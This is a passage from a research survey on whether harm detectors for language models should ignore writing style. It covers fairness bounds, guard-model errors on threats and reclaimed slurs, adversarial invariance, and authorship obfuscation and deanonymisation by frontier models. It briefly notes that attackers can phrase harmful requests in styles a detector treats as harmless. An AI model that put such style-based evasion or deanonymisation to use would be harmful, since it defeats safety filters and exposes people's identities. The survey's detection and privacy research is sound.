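3. The distance from 10% to t plus the distance from t to 2% is at least the distance from 10% to 2%. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 8 percentage points.

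At least one style must then have an error rate of 4% or more. That sounds small, but harmful requests are rare, so it can mean missing a large share of them. With 1,000 requests in each style, the best possible results are:

| Flag rate in both styles | Harmful verse missed | Harmless prose blocked | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 980 | 12 points, including 20 missed prose requests |
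| 2% | 80 of 100 | 0 of 980 | 8 points |
| 6% | 40 of 100 | 40 of 980 | 8 points |
| 10% | 0 of 100 | 80 of 980 | 8 points |

A better model can't get below the bound, because the proof uses only the harm rates and the flag rates. Allowing the flag rates to differ by 3 points lowers the bound from 8 points to 5, and a detector with no errors is possible only if they differ by at least 8 points.

The bound also applies to representations. If the activations for verse and prose have the same overall distribution, any detector that reads only those activations flags both at the same rate. Zhao and Gordon demonstrated the effect on census data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. They trained a network to predict who earned that much, while penalising it if a second network could tell a person's sex from its representation. With the strongest penalty, the gap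 between the flag rates for men and women shrank from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, but the sum of the two error rates rose from 27.5% to 36.0%. Erasing style from activations could also increase errors if style and harm are correlated in the data.

A developer can avoid the problem by writing every request, harmful or harmless, in every style. Harm is then equally common in each style, so the bound is zero. On such a set, a detector whose verdicts don't change with style flags the same share of requests in each style.

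### Which kind to aim for, and what it costs

The most useful goal for harm detection is a detector that gives the same verdict when a text is rewritten in another style with the same content, and that has low error rates in every style. A perfect detector meets both conditions, even if harm is more common in some styles than in others. It is better still if the detector's scores also stay the same, because developers can then move the threshold without making the verdict depend on style. The model's internal representations do not need to be invariant, since a probe can work without using the style information in the activations. A chat model also needs that information to answer in the style a user wants.

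Comparing error rates between groups is a useful check when faithful rewrites are hard to get, as with dialects. Average accuracy can't replace this check because it can hide poor performance on one group. One filter that Kim and colleagues trained was right 95.0% of the time on average but only 68.2% on its worst group of prompts. Unequal error rates may still come from a different mix of topics, as in the table of invented detectors.

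Biased labels can make error rates misleading too. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, studied data in which group membership affects the recorded label but not the truth. Toxicity data may be like this if annotators overrate the offensiveness of African American English. Under their assumptions, an invariant predictor has equal flag rates across groups, but its error rates against the biased labels can differ. In a simulation with census data, making a predictor invariant lowered its accuracy on the biased data from 82.8% to 77.0% but raised it on unbiased data from 80.3% to 82.0%. Some of the apparent drop in accuracy from invariance can therefore come from errors in the test labels.

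An invariant detector gives up any evidence that style provides. If requests in verse are harmful more often than requests in prose, verse is a reason to be more suspicious of an ambiguous request. But a detector that uses this evidence can wrongly flag more innocent people who write in verse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups, where a given score corresponds to the same probability in both. At a shared threshold, the false-positive rate was 26.7% in the group with the higher base rate and 9.3% in the other.

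Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, measured how discouraging classifiers from using a shortcut affects their accuracy. They trained classifiers on book reviews, news and film plots, using two training sets in which the shortcut was useful to different degrees, and penalised reliance on features whose link to the label varied between the sets. Across nine experiments, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, but raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut suggested the wrong label. None of these tasks involved harm detection, where misleading shortcuts are a particular concern because attackers can choose whichever style a detector associates with harmless requests.

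## When the style is part of the harm

The case for a style-invariant detector rests on the assumption that two texts with the same content are equally harmful. This assumption holds fairly well for requests for dangerous instructions, but it fails for insults, threats and slurs, where much of the harm can come from the wording.

### Whether two wordings can say the same thing

In *The Status of Style* (1975), the philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected the formula that content is what a text says and style is how it says it. He doubted that two different wordings ever say exactly the same thing, so he didn't think style could be a choice between exact synonyms. He also thought that a writer's subject matter can be part of their style, as when one historian explains the past through battles and another through social change. But he kept the distinction between style and content, which for him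 required only that people can say nearly the same thing in very different ways, and very different things in much the same way.

Linguists have a similar dispute. Sociolinguists study how people's choices between linguistic variants depend on class, age or setting. In *The Sociolinguistic Variable*, Hoenisch describes these variants as alternative ways of saying the same thing that differ in social significance. In *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, Lavandera (1978) questioned how far that description applies. It suits pronunciation, because saying "walkin'" for "walking" doesn't change what the word refers to. It is harder to apply to grammar, where "The window got broken" and "Somebody broke the window" can report the same event, but only the second mentions a person. Lavandera proposed requiring variants to be comparable in function rather than identical in meaning.

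"The damn dog is on the sofa" reports the same fact as "The dog is on the sofa", but it also expresses the speaker's irritation. Potts's *The expressive dimension* treats this kind of meaning as separate from descriptive meaning. Expressive words affect the conversation as soon as someone says them, and speakers struggle to paraphrase them. A rewrite that keeps every fact can therefore still lose part of the meaning.

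Philosophers disagree about where the offence in a slur comes from:

- Kent Bach puts it in the description. As Jeshion (2017), in *Loaded Words and Expressive Words*, explains, he takes a slur to mean the neutral name of a group plus "and therefore contemptible".
- Hedger (2012), in *The Semantics of Racial Slurs*, argues that slurs express contempt and describe nothing. He points out that the offence survives negation: saying that someone is not a member of a group still insults the group if the speaker uses the slur.
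- Geoffrey Nunberg, whose view Hess (2020) summarises and criticises, holds that a slur has the same semantic content as the neutral name. The offence comes from its association with the way bigoted speakers talk.

If Bach is right, replacing a slur with the neutral name changes the content, and harmfulness could still depend on content alone. If Nunberg is right, the two versions have the same content but differ in harm, so harmfulness doesn't depend on content alone. A developer doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the replacement removes the insult on all three accounts.

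In practice, two wordings only need to be equivalent for a stated purpose. For a request for information, a sensible test is whether the same answer would work for both. The three versions of the painted-shut window question pass because the same advice helps all three people.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, also judge equivalence relative to the purpose of the rewrite. They made two more positive versions of the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President". In one, the "Great Presidents" strengthen ties over lunch. In the other, China's president lunches with Brazil's first lady. The first adds praise, as the rewrite was meant to, while the second gets a fact wrong. On a test set of 500 rewrites with such contrasts, many standard similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgements of preserved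 content, because they did not account for the intended change.

Equivalence for a purpose is enough for dangerous instructions. It gives a different result for abuse, because an abuse detector has to account for how the words affect readers.

### Toxicity treated as a style

Researchers in text style transfer draw the line between style and content inconsistently. According to the 2024 overview *Text Style Transfer*, the field takes its styles, such as politeness, formality and sentiment, from the labels in its datasets. A 2020 review, also titled *Text Style Transfer*, acknowledges that sentiment may not be a style at all. In an example from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), one system turned a complaint about "really slow and lazy service" into garbled praise for service that is "always great", reversing what the reviewer said. Troiano and colleagues argue that an attribute is not a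 suitable goal for style transfer if it cannot change without a loss of content.

The field also treats toxicity as a style. *SynthDetoxM* (2025) describes detoxification as making a text "non-toxic in style" while keeping its meaning, but defines toxicity as harmful, offensive or inappropriate language. *GPT-DETOX* (2024) uses nearly 2,000 offensive Reddit comments with gentler paraphrases. The offensive category includes hate speech and threats of violence, but a threat is still a threat if a polite paraphrase keeps its meaning.

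Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) recognised the problem when they built *ParaDetox*, a large detoxification dataset. They asked crowd workers to remove the offence from 21,000 toxic sentences but keep the meaning, and other workers checked that each rewrite did both. The rewriters could decline a sentence if removing the offence would change its meaning, as with "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?" The researchers left such sentences out of the dataset.

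About 60% of the sentences (12,610) had an approved paraphrase. The other 40% doesn't measure how often toxicity lies in the content, because some of those sentences were meaningless or weren't toxic to begin with. But the selection favours sentences whose toxicity is easy to separate from their meaning. Even so, some pairs lose content. *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models* (2022) lists one in which "delete the page and shut up" becomes "Please delete the page", which drops the demand to shut up.

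If toxicity is a style, a toxicity detector can't ignore all style. A detector that did would give both sentences in every *ParaDetox* pair the same label, even though one is toxic and the other isn't, so its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. To avoid this, a developer has to list the features that the detector should ignore, such as verse, dialect or legal phrasing, and leave contempt off the list.

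### Hard cases

"I'm going to kill you" can be a threat from a stalker or a joke between friends playing cards. A detector given only those words must label both the same way, however well it is trained. If 3 in 100 messages with this wording are real threats, the detector makes the fewest errors by labeling all 100 harmless, and misses all three threats. To tell threats from jokes, it needs the tone of the surrounding text, the earlier messages or some knowledge of the people involved.

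Without that context, language models can make inconsistent assumptions about what the writer meant. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, filling each template with the names of seven groups. In one template, the speaker says they are going to murder someone. GLM-5.3-Flash described this as a "hyperbolic expression of frustration" when the target was "that woman", but as an explicit threat when it was "that trans person". HateCheck labels both versions hateful.

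The problem went beyond one template. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. In most of these cases, the stated reason was that the sentence was personal or did not target a group. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not significantly reduce either gap. All four models still had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) above 95%. The study varied the target, not the style, so it is only indirect evidence about threats and jokes.

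A reclaimed slur is similarly ambiguous, because the same word can express pride or contempt. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", so affectionate use within a group should pass. But in the audit by Chance and Chang, Llama Guard 3 flagged many reclaimed uses, and the guard model WildGuard flagged all of them. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two of the systems did better, both with the help of added definitions.

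A more lenient policy is not enough. When Chance and Chang added a line to the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model raised fewer false alarms but became more likely to miss real abuse.

Style may help tell the two uses apart if it shows which community the writer belongs to. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether a writer was LGBTQ+ and combined what it learned with a hate speech model. On Italian and Spanish texts, the combination did about as well as a strong ordinary classifier, so the benefit is unproven. If such clues help, rewriting a post to hide its author would remove them.

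Harassment can also lie almost entirely in tone. A colleague who writes "Do tell me if the form was too difficult for you" under every report is mocking the recipient, while "Tell me if the form was unclear" is an ordinary offer of help. Troiano and colleagues note that rhetorical questions, comparisons, jokes and sarcasm can all make a text abusive without swear words. They also describe a detoxification system that could not handle ordinary words used offensively. A neutral rewrite of the colleague's message would probably make it read as an ordinary offer of help.

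Sarcasm can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so "What a wonderful colleague you've been" may be praise or an accusation. Wang and Song found a related problem in film reviews that crowd workers had minimally edited to reverse their sentiment. All four models misclassified the same 170 of about 4,880 texts, and 83 of those were negative reviews edited to be positive. The models' explanations for these pointed to leftover negativity or sarcasm. The models may have been right about some of them, because changing a few words doesn't always change the tone.

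Quotation also causes false positives. MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In some of its explanations, the model identified the quotation but still treated the quoted words as objectionable.

A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is a simpler case, because a correct answer gives the reader the same dangerous knowledge whether the request is written as a blunt question, a legal letter or a sonnet.

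### Harms of information and harms of expression

These cases suggest two kinds of harm. A harm of information comes from what someone can do with the facts in a text or in the answer to it. A harm of expression comes at least partly from the effect of the words on the people they address or describe. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a neutral rewrite that keeps every fact. If the rewrite would be just as harmful, the harm is one of information.

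| Text | What a neutral rewrite does | Should style affect the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a dangerous recipe in verse | Still asks for the recipe | Mostly no |
| Threat, or a joke in the same words | Can make the joke look like a threat | Yes, where it shows whether the writer is serious |
| Slur used with contempt or with pride | Removes both the contempt and the pride | Yes |
| Mocking message to a colleague | Keeps the question but removes the mockery | Yes |
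| Sarcastic praise | Can turn an accusation into a compliment | Yes |

Style can be part of the harm even when the harm comes from information. Troiano and colleagues count rewriting expert language for lay readers as style transfer. A plain version of a dangerous technical protocol may contain the same facts, but more people can follow it. This matters more for a detector that judges answers than for one that judges requests.

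Even when style is part of the harm, the harm doesn't depend on every feature of style. Writing a serious threat in verse, or an insult in a legal letter, doesn't change what it is. A text shouldn't count as abusive because of its dialect, although the dialect can help a reader understand what the writer means. An abuse detector should therefore ignore some features of style and respond to others.

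The same text can cause some harm that depends on its style and some that doesn't. If someone posts a woman's home address with a string of insults, the address is dangerous in any style, but the harm from the insults depends on their wording. A detector that scores each harm separately can be invariant to style for the address and sensitive to tone for the insults, which is harder with a single overall score.

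### Excessive invariance

Researchers call it excessive invariance when a model ignores differences that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found this problem in image classifiers. They could change the main content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out two opposite errors. Let f(x) be the model's label for an input x, let O(x) be the correct label, and let x* be a slightly changed version of x. Then

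- the model is too sensitive if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x);
- the model is too invariant if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x).

The usual defence against the first error is to train a model to ignore all changes up to a certain size. This causes the second error when a small change alters the correct answer. Changing 20 pixels in one image of a handwritten 3 turned it into a 5, but a model trained to ignore changes of that size would still label it a 3. Text has the same problem. Putting a request into verse changes nearly every word but can leave its aim intact, while replacing a group's name with a slur changes one word and makes the text abusive.

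Tramèr and colleagues tested the effect by altering images of digits and asking 40 people what they saw. One model was mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of test images after any change within a set limit. It agreed with people on 63% of 100 images altered automatically within that limit, and on 12% of 50 images altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the model had kept its original answers for images that now showed different digits.

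They also proved that building a distance measure that always rates label-preserving changes as smaller than label-changing ones is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Similarly, anyone who could always tell whether two texts were equally abusive could detect abuse by comparing each new text with a few labelled examples. A developer therefore can't expect a general-purpose similarity score to pick out the rewrites that a detector should ignore.

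Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same tradeoff in text. They trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, randomly swapping words for synonyms to make it robust. Attacks with synonyms, which should not change the answer, then fooled it 11% of the time, down from 36%. But attacks that swapped one word for an antonym, which usually should change the answer, fooled it 63% of the time, up from 56%. The model's accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, so a standard test would have missed its increased weakness to antonyms.

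Chen, Ji and Evans then trained the model to represent synonym versions as close to the original and antonym versions as far from it. Compared with ordinary training, the better of two variants cut the success rate of antonym attacks to 34% and of synonym attacks to 26%, though training on synonyms alone protected better against synonym attacks. They also tried toxic comments, but attacks that added toxic words already succeeded almost every time, so they could not measure a tradeoff.

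None of these experiments trained a hate speech detector to ignore style, so the risk that such a detector would become too invariant is inferred from results on digits and sentence pairs. A developer could apply the same remedy by pairing each insult with a verse version that should keep its label and a neutral version that should lose it, then training the detector to tell the two kinds of rewrite apart.

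## What authorship obfuscation removes from a text and what it leaves

Authorship obfuscation is a practical test of whether style can be removed without changing the content. Existing tools hide many authors from a classifier trained only on their original writing. They work less well against a classifier trained on rewritten texts, and they often fail when the content itself points to the author.

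### From imitation to prompted rewriting

Writers can disguise their style by imitating someone else's by hand. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a man who murdered his wife and then emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists could still tell the two apart because he used semicolons for a different grammatical function.

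Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, review the automatic methods that followed:

- Round-trip translation turns a text into another language and back, which replaces some of the author's phrasing with the translation system's. The result can sound unnatural and lose meaning.
- Rule-based systems expand contractions or swap words for synonyms. They are fast, but they also cost fluency and meaning.
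- Mutant-X (2019) uses a genetic algorithm, a search that makes many altered copies and keeps the most promising ones. It replaces words in this way until its own attribution classifier gets the author wrong.
- A4NT (2018) trains two neural networks against each other. One rewrites the text, and the other tries to recognise who wrote it.
- ALISON (2024) has a classifier that looks at sequences of characters and parts of speech. It replaces the phrases that reveal most to that classifier.
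- JAMDEC (2024) has a small language model write the text again, with constraints on the words it may choose.
- StyleRemix (2024) moves a text along seven scales, including formality, length and directness, with a small add-on to a language model for each.

Mutant-X and ALISON both edit a text until they fool a classifier of their own, and a real attacker may use one that relies on other clues. Newer methods simply ask a language model to paraphrase the text, hide the author's identity and keep the meaning. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, add a description of what to hide:

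1. They take five texts by the author.
2. A small language model, usually Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, summarises the author's habits under four headings: sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation.
3. The same model receives this profile and a new text, with instructions to suppress those habits and keep the meaning.

Suppose a profile of a writer's style lists clipped sentences, slang and exclamation marks. Obfuscation might turn "Window's painted shut!! Third flat in a row, gutted" into "The window in my flat is painted shut, as the windows were in my previous two flats." This removes the slang and exclamation marks but keeps the fact that the writer has had the same trouble in three flats, and a friend who knows that could guess who wrote it.

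### Is the author hidden, the meaning kept and the text readable?

The organisers of PAN 2016 wanted obfuscated text to be safe, sound and sensible, and researchers now usually measure all three automatically. Khan and colleagues used 15,070 blog posts by ten authors and 3,959 Google reviews by nine.

To test safety, they trained a classifier on the original texts and used it to attribute the rewrites to authors. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of its attributions to an author that are correct with the share of that author's texts that it finds. A perfect score is 100. For soundness, they turned each text and its rewrite into lists of numbers and measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction. For sensibility, they used perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts each next token. Ordinary, fluent text has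 low perplexity.

These are the results for the blog posts:

| Version | Attribution F1 | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.45 | 1 | 41 |
| Heavy noise | 7.13 | 0.589 | 8,770 |
| Lighter noise | 58.10 | 0.812 | 928 |
| ALISON | 29.53 | 0.704 | 368 |
| Style profile, Llama 3.2 | 26.02 | 0.702 | 42 |
| Style profile, MiniCPM3 | 49.46 | 0.820 | 62 |

The two noise methods come from differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness to limit what an output can reveal about its input. Here, a language model paraphrases each post but picks its words partly at random. Heavy noise hides the authors best except on the Google reviews, where the classifier's F1 was 23.42, against 20.76 for the style profile with Llama. It hides them only by making the text close to unreadable, and with lighter noise the classifier recognises authors almost as well as before.

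Leaving out the readability test would have reversed the ranking on the blogs. One common summary score takes the similarity to the original and subtracts the share of the attribution F1 that remains:

gain = similarity − (F1 after rewriting ÷ F1 before)

The Llama rewrites score 0.702 − 26.02/66.45 = 0.31, and heavy noise scores higher, at 0.589 − 7.13/66.45 = 0.48, even though it makes the text unreadable. Khan and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that penalises a rise in perplexity, which gives the Llama rewrites 0.44 and heavy noise 0.19.

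The similarity score also misses some changes in meaning. One blogger mentioned an article "on human stupidity", which the Llama rewrite turned into a piece "about human behavior patterns". Khan and colleagues present this as a successful rewrite, and it does keep the outline of the post, but it replaces the blunt word "stupidity" with a neutral phrase.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that losing content can also make an obfuscator look better than it is. A classifier may fail to recognise an author simply because the author's favourite subjects have disappeared. The results for the two rewriters in the table are consistent with this, since MiniCPM3 stayed closer to the original posts than Llama and hid their authors much less well.

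The profile seems to contribute little. When Khan and colleagues asked Llama for a neutral style without a profile, the F1 on the blogs was 24.10, slightly better than with one, at nearly the same similarity (0.694). Asking only for a paraphrase left a higher F1 of 36.61 but kept more of the original, with a similarity of 0.752. On the Google reviews, a profile that covered only length did as well as the full one. Much of the effect may therefore come from the language model replacing the author's phrasing with its own. Shokri and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models impose a distinctive style on whatever they paraphrase.

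### An attacker who trains on rewritten text

The classifier in these tests had not been trained on rewritten texts, which may explain part of its failure. A determined attacker would guess the rewriting method, run it on known texts by each suspect and train on the results. Khan and colleagues tried this on the Google reviews. Before retraining, the classifier's F1 was 77 on the originals and about 21 on the rewrites. Training on rewritten text raised the score on the rewrites to 35, recovering about a quarter of the loss. Random guessing among nine authors would score roughly 11, so the rewrites still held a good deal of information about who wrote them, in leftover style, content or both.

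Older methods look much weaker in a 2026 comparison by Liu, Zhou and colleagues. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* uses 500 emails from each of seven employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails became public during a federal investigation. One classifier used counts of words and word pairs, and the other used a neural model's summary of each email. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives 0.143.

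| Version of the emails | F1, word counts | F1, neural model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.825 | 0.691 |
| Names and other identifiers masked | 0.672 | 0.618 |
| JAMDEC | 0.816 | 0.696 |
| StyleRemix, one target style for everyone | 0.737 | 0.664 |
| StyleRemix, a separate target for each author | 0.970 | 0.845 |
| DiSan | 0.221 | 0.203 |

JAMDEC barely helped, and one version of StyleRemix, which steers each author towards a different style, made authors easier to identify than in the original emails. If one employee's emails all become terse and another's all become formal, a classifier can learn the new difference, but only from rewritten emails. The classifiers here were therefore presumably adaptive, which would also help explain why JAMDEC did so badly.

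Masking identifiers leaves nearly all of the style in place, yet it hid the authors better than JAMDEC or either version of StyleRemix. The people, companies and places mentioned in the emails must therefore help identify the Enron employees who wrote them.

DiSan, the clear winner, is Liu and colleagues' own method. It trains a model to rewrite text from two internal streams, one meant for the facts and one for the style of the source. The Enron test measured only attribution, so it doesn't rule out that DiSan hid the authors by damaging the emails. On a second dataset, of synthetic financial documents, DiSan lowered the attribution F1 only from 0.90 to 0.89. The seven sources in that dataset mostly held different types of document, such as annual reports or supply agreements, and changing a document's style doesn't change its type.

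### Why content gives authors away

An attacker no longer needs a list of suspects or samples of their writing to identify who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave frontier models without web access a single text and asked who wrote it. To test paraphrasing as a defence, they had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the style less identifiable and keep the content. Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name each text's author. The table gives the share of texts they attributed correctly, averaged over the two rewrites.

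| Texts | Opus 5.5, before → after | Gemini 4 Argon, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% → 15.6% | 40.7% → 14.9% |
| Published peer reviews | 20.8% → 14.8% | 23.5% → 15.2% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% → 10.4% | 10.0% → 6.9% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 20.1% → 16.3% | 18.6% → 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% → 31.4% | 31.7% → 25.0% |

Paraphrasing hid who wrote private reviews far better than it hid who wrote papers or fiction, and it protected famous authors least. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 had rated as very familiar, the model named the writer of 32 before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because all six people who wrote the private reviews were also familiar to Opus 5.5. The large drop in identification for those reviews comes from only these six writers and may not hold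 for other people.

Papers are hard to disguise because few people could have written them. Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers on language technology, giving it different amounts of information about each. Given five keywords and asked to name two researchers who work on the topic, the model named one of the paper's authors for 12% of papers. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named an author for 76%. The increase from 53% to 76% could come from the style of the full text or from its additional content, such as the methods and references. But paraphrasing lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers by only about three points, so style probably contributed less than content, unless the paraphrases left much of the style in place.

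The topic of a paper is almost no help in identifying its reviewer. Opus 5.5 named the correct reviewer 2.0% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, compared with 28.4% from the review itself. What a reviewer chooses to say about the paper can still help identify them, even after paraphrasing. For example, some reviewers cite their own work, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep those citations. Only 106 of the 1,559 published reviews contained such a citation, but they make up about a third of the reviews that Opus 5.5 attributed correctly.

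When models explain their guesses about who wrote a text, they cite both style and content. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of a paper on economic growth and wellbeing, citing the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of a long-running debate, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. A paraphrase can change the spelling and syntax, but removing the specialist's view would change the review's content. In 5,000 conference reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often when it mentioned the review's format. These explanations are only suggestive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

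These figures probably understate the risk today, because Desai and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2, the best model at naming authors, on the paraphrases. On the original Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 31%, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5.

### Why averages mislead

For each of 25 people who wrote Yelp reviews, film reviews or blogs, Shokri and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether that person had written a given text. They then had Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 paraphrase the texts. The strongest classifier's average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.94 to 0.50 after paraphrasing by Llama and to 0.63 after paraphrasing by GPT-4.

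Few authors' results were close to those averages. After Llama paraphrased the texts, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0 for one film reviewer but from 0.98 to 0.84 for another. A statistical test suggested that the authors fell into two groups, those Llama hid well and those it barely hid. The test found no clear split for GPT-4, and 25 authors are too few to settle the question.

Which authors remained identifiable also depended on the model that paraphrased them. For a third film reviewer, the F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.47 with Llama but stayed at 0.98 with GPT-4. The attacker's choice of classifier mattered just as much. After GPT-4 paraphrased one Yelp user's reviews, a classifier built on a neural language model still scored 0.84, while two classifiers that used features such as punctuation and word length scored 0.28 or less. Testing against only those two would have wrongly suggested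 that the paraphrasing had hidden the author's identity.

Shokri and colleagues also tried a prompt tailored to each author. They found the feature a classifier relied on most to recognise that person and asked the language model to change it. This worked better than the general prompt and reduced the differences between authors. They did not measure whether the paraphrases kept their meaning, so Llama may have outperformed GPT-4 by changing more of the content.

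### Rewritten text has a style of its own

Obfuscation is less useful if an attacker can recognise the text as machine-rewritten, because the attacker then knows to use a classifier trained on rewrites. ALISON's output has nine times the perplexity of the original blog posts under a language model, which should make it fairly easy to spot. The Llama rewrites are almost as fluent as the originals, but fluent text can still show signs that a machine wrote it.

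Zeng and Nini found such marks when they had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, using samples of each person's writing. Six verification methods then tested whether the imitated person was the author. They mostly rejected the imitations, and elaborate prompts worked no better overall than a one-sentence instruction. Two of the neural methods, LUAR and STAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people.

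The likely reason is that people repeat their favourite words and constructions. GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary and were less predictable than the writing they imitated. Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR and STAR may be detecting machine-written text, even though they weren't built to do so.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be better mimics. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. Opus 5.5 rated 166 of these users as familiar and could also identify them from real comments. For 45% of those 166, it mistook at least one imitation for the user's own writing. Since the same model wrote and judged the imitations, an independent verifier might make this mistake less often.

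Frontier models can also often identify text that a person wrote and a machine rewrote. Desai and colleagues had models judge separately who supplied a document's ideas and who wrote its prose. For documents with human ideas that a language model had written up, rewritten or polished, Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose as machine-written in 81% of cases and the ideas as human in 99%. Some of the edits it missed may have been tiny, because one dataset includes versions with only about 2% of the words changed. It did not label the prose of any fully human document in the sample as machine-written.

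### What carries over to harm detection

Rewriting replaces one style with another, so it can't produce a text with no style. Replacing the style may be enough for harm detection, provided every text ends up in the same one. If a rewriter gives verse one new style and legal prose another, a detector can still tell them apart and treat them differently, as the Enron emails show.

A harm detector should also be trained on the kind of text it will classify. A classifier trained on rewritten text makes authorship obfuscation harder, because it finds signs of the author that a classifier without that training misses. Similarly, if signs of harm survive rewriting in an altered form, retraining a harm detector on rewritten requests may help it detect some of them.

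Authorship attribution is a poor measure of how neutral a rewrite's style is. A model may still identify the author because some of the style remains, but it may equally be relying on a citation, a rare specialism or the names of colleagues. If the model can no longer identify the author, the rewriter may have removed the style or the content. A developer who wants to know whether a harm detector can judge the rewrite in place of the original needs to check directly whether the harmful content is still there.

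Clues to an author's identity are spread over style and content, so an obfuscator that keeps all the content can't always succeed. A harm detector has an easier task because it only has to keep the signal of harm and can ignore everything else. A neutral version of a request can still sound like its author, as long as it asks for the same thing.

This advantage shrinks when the harm lies partly in the style, as with insults and threats. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* how much a rewrite can lose in a similar case. They wanted to share students' forum posts without revealing who wrote them. Their method splits each post into a bulleted summary of its content and a template of its structure. A language model then writes a new post from the two, using posts by students with a similar style as examples.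 To check whether the new posts were still useful, they trained small classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on real posts.

One classifier identified the subject of a post, which depends mostly on content, and another predicted how confused the student was, which shows largely in tone. When the language model worked from the bulleted summaries alone, the first classifier's score fell by 1.9 points compared with training on the originals, and the second's fell by 10.1. Adding the templates and style examples reduced the losses to 0.1 and 0.3 points. The two tasks use different metrics, so the losses are only roughly comparable.

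Keeping a text's tone can make its writer easier to identify. On posts from a large American university, Li and colleagues found that several methods that preserved less of the students' style also made the students harder to identify. A harm detector doesn't have to hide anyone's identity, so it can keep the tone wherever it matters.

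## How far models separate style from content in their representations

A detector could avoid rewriting the text by using only the part of the model's representation that holds the content, if such a part exists. Researchers have tried to separate style from content in representations since 2017, first to rewrite sentences and later to compare writing styles. They have often made style count for much less than content, or the reverse, but have rarely removed either completely.

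### Two vectors for one sentence

Early style transfer systems had to learn without seeing the same sentence in two styles, because such pairs were scarce. Shen, Lei and colleagues trained theirs on unrelated Yelp sentences, 250,000 negative and 350,000 positive, and treated sentiment as the style. As Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, describe it, an encoder turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) that should hold only content. A generator then turns the vector and a chosen style back into a sentence. Training has two goals:

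1. Encoding a sentence and decoding it in its own style should return the same sentence, which keeps the content in the vector.
2. Sentences decoded in the other style should look, as a group, like real sentences in that style. Another network tries to tell the two groups apart, and the system learns to fool it.

The method assumes that both sets of sentences have the same mix of content. If most complaints were about service and most praise was about food, the second goal would reward the system for rewriting complaints about service as praise for food. Human judges found that 41.5% of the rewrites reversed the sentiment and kept the content. One of the others also changed the content, turning "i love the ladies here!" into "i hate the doctor here!"

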